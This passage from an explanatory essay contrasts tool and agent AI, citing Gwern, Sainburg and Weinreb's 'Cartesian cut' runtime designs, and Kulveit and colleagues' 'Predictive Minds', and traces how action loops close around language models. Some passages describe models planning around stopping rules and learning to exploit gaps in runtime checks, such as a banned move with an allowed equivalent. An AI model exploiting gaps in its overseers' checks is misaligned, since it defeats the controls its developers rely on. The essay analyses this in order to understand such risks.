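Another way to weaken the loop is to stop the program from making moves. Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced this idea in 2011, distinguished a *tool*, which works out the best action and displays it, from an *agent*, which also carries it out. A chess engine can be either, and it runs the same search whether it shows a student the best line it found or plays the first move itself.

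The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will usually end up preferring systems that act, partly because waiting for a person slows a system down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, an infinitely fast program can at most double the overall speed. The faster the program, the larger the person's share of the total time. AlphaGo Zero's search took 0.4 seconds per move. If a person took another 9.6 seconds to check and play each move, removing the person would make play 25 times as fast, while making the search instant would save only 4% of the time.

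Gwern's example from chess is *advanced chess*, in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose among the engine's suggestions, which still improved the results. From around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

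The other part of the argument is that acting helps a system learn better. AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict moves in human games, which brought them to professional level, and self-play then took them beyond any human. A system that acts can choose which positions to learn about and see what its own mistakes lead to. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

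The history of advanced chess is good evidence about chess, where everyone agrees on what winning is, but weaker evidence about decisions in which a person must say which outcomes are acceptable. Gwern also allows that laws and fears of rare disasters may slow the change, and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow tools will win out economically anyway. A tool can also learn much of what an agent has found out. DeepMind's chess transformer, for example, became strong by learning from Stockfish's evaluations.

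Even if people keep using tools, the loop doesn't disappear. When a person follows an engine's advice, the next position the engine receives depends on that advice. Suppose the engine recommends move a in position s, and the person plays it with probability q and otherwise plays b. The chance that the engine next receives position s″ is then

q × P(s″ | s, a) + (1 − q) × P(s″ | s, b).

At q = 1 the engine has as much influence on the game as if it moved the pieces itself. People tend to check advice less as they come to trust it, which raises q. If the person rejects a move, the engine's next search starts from the position that results from the move they played instead, so an adviser corrects for interference just as a player does.

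Gwern finds the same pattern in Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as an example of a typical tool. Drivers follow its routes, their cars change the traffic, and their phones report the new traffic back. Google also presumably tests changes to the service and keeps those that increase its use. Gwern therefore calls it a "secret agent". YouTube went further when it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. According to its lead developer, the new system took into account how recommendations change what people watch later, and it produced YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still chose what to click, but YouTube had given its recommender the kind of credit for later inputs that Krueger and colleagues were trying to withhold.

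A person who makes the moves for a program limits it only if they are willing and able to refuse its advice. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes an agentic system as an interaction between humans, agents and their environment. Under this description, an engine and a player who follows its advice form one system with an ordinary move loop.

### Goals and stopping rules outside the model

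People can also let a system act but keep control of it in separate software. The small program that turned a move predictor into a chess player is one example. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes most systems built on language models this way. The model writes text, and the surrounding software, the *runtime*, turns the text into actions. The runtime also stores memories, grants permissions, determines whether to retry a failed action, and stops the system. The model's input contains these rules only if the runtime puts them there.

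Sainburg and Weinreb use the term *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes' separation of mind and body, for the division within a system between the part that predicts and the part that controls. Arbital's older term, *Cartesian agent*, refers instead to an agent separate from its environment, like Alexei with his video game. Sainburg and Weinreb compare three designs that put control in different places.

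| Design | Where control lies | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | Planning, checking and advice from a system that doesn't act by itself | Persuasive or overconfident advice can still steer people, who may stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between the model and the runtime | Quick development, and actions that developers can record, test and block | Small changes to the runtime can alter behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks |
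| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the trained model | Better recovery when something unexpected happens | People have fewer places to inspect or stop the system |

A chess engine in analysis mode is a bounded service. A language model whose moves pass through a program that checks their legality is a Cartesian agent. A hypothetical example of an integrated agent is a network that has learned for itself when to think longer, what to remember between games and when to resign.

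The drawbacks of the middle design come from the limited information that passes between model and runtime. Everything the model needs to know about its situation has to fit into text, and somebody has to think of including it. DeepMind's chess transformer had a similar problem because its input left out earlier positions, and the repetition check its designers added outside the network only partly fixed it. Sainburg and Weinreb also point to a safety problem. A poor runtime can make a model look less capable than it is, and a small improvement to the runtime can then enable abilities that nobody had tested.

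How well a rule in the runtime restrains a system depends on whether the system can plan around it. Suppose the runtime stops every chess game after 40 moves and counts it as a draw. If the search includes this rule, the program will plan around it, stalling when its position is worse and hurrying when its position is better. If the search doesn't include the rule, the program may still be preparing a checkmate when the game stops. In both cases the program makes no 41st move, so the rule limits how long the program acts but can't determine what it does before then.

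Sainburg and Weinreb expect control to shift to the model unless people deliberately resist the change. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, with rewards for the results. A model can then learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error, even if the runtime looks the same. The runtime can still block an action, but the model has more control over which actions it attempts, and it may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. The forbidden checkmate is a simple example of such a gap, because the software banned one move but allowed an equivalent one. Sainburg and Weinreb base their forecast on current training methods and the commercial appeal of the results, not on experiments comparing the three designs.

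*Critique of Agent Model* (2026), a position paper by Eric Xing and collaborators, would not count most such systems as true agents, because it requires goals, decisions and self-regulation to be internal to the system. Xing and collaborators call systems "agentic" if their competence lies in workflows engineers built around them, and "agentive" if it is internal. By this standard, designers who keep goals and stopping rules outside the model prevent it from being an agent. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but a move has the same effects on the board wherever the goal is stored.

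### How far the loop has closed around language models

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, claimed that language models were already close to being agents of another kind. They used *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which a living thing tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by changing its predictions or by acting on the world to make them come true. A language model also learns by reducing its prediction errors. They thought it lacked only a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

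The acting half was there already, they argued, because a model's text affects the world in at least four ways. People publish it on web pages, carry out plans that it contains, feed it into other software, and pick up ideas from it. But the model hardly ever perceived these effects. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and mostly without the results of what the previous one had written. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close by three routes, each tighter than the one before:

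1. Text from one model stays on the internet and enters the training data of the next.
2. Developers use people's conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
3. A model learns continuously, with its own outputs and people's responses as the training signal.

They expected developers to pursue tighter loops for commercial reasons, since people want models that adapt quickly and work independently. They also predicted that closing the loop would make models more self-aware and give them a tendency to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

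The last prediction needs more than a loop. If a model's text ends up in its successor's training data, its outputs have changed later inputs, but training rewards the successor for predicting that text and doesn't reward the earlier model for writing it. By Demski's argument, such training should mostly not teach models to make the world more predictable. An outer loop could change this, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If developers scored each version on conversations with its own users and kept the best, they would be running something like population-based training, and might favour models that make their users easier to predict. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another. They offered no experiment to show that this happens.

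By 2026, the loop had closed most clearly within a single task. In the systems that Sainburg and Weinreb describe, a model requests an action, such as a search or running a program, and the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the result to choose its next action, and this repeats until a stopping rule ends it. This is a move loop like the one in chess, with tools in place of the opponent. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues had counted web search as a minimal version of this loop. The loop also brings the risks of feeding a predictor its own outputs, including the auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence.

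The loop has also closed in part of the training. Reinforcement learning on sequences of tool use gives a model credit for the results of its earlier actions, which a model trained only to predict recorded text never gets. This route differs from the three that Kulveit and colleagues listed because the actions take place in training tasks, not in conversations with the public. It is closer to AlphaZero's self-play.

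Continuous learning during use, the tightest of their routes, is much less common. Sainburg and Weinreb list ongoing adaptation as a feature of integrated agents, which they describe as harder to build and less widely used than tool-using agents. A typical tool-using model in 2026 is therefore much like a frozen network in a match. It can respond to a failed action within seconds by trying another, but the failure changes its parameters only if developers later train the model on a record of it.
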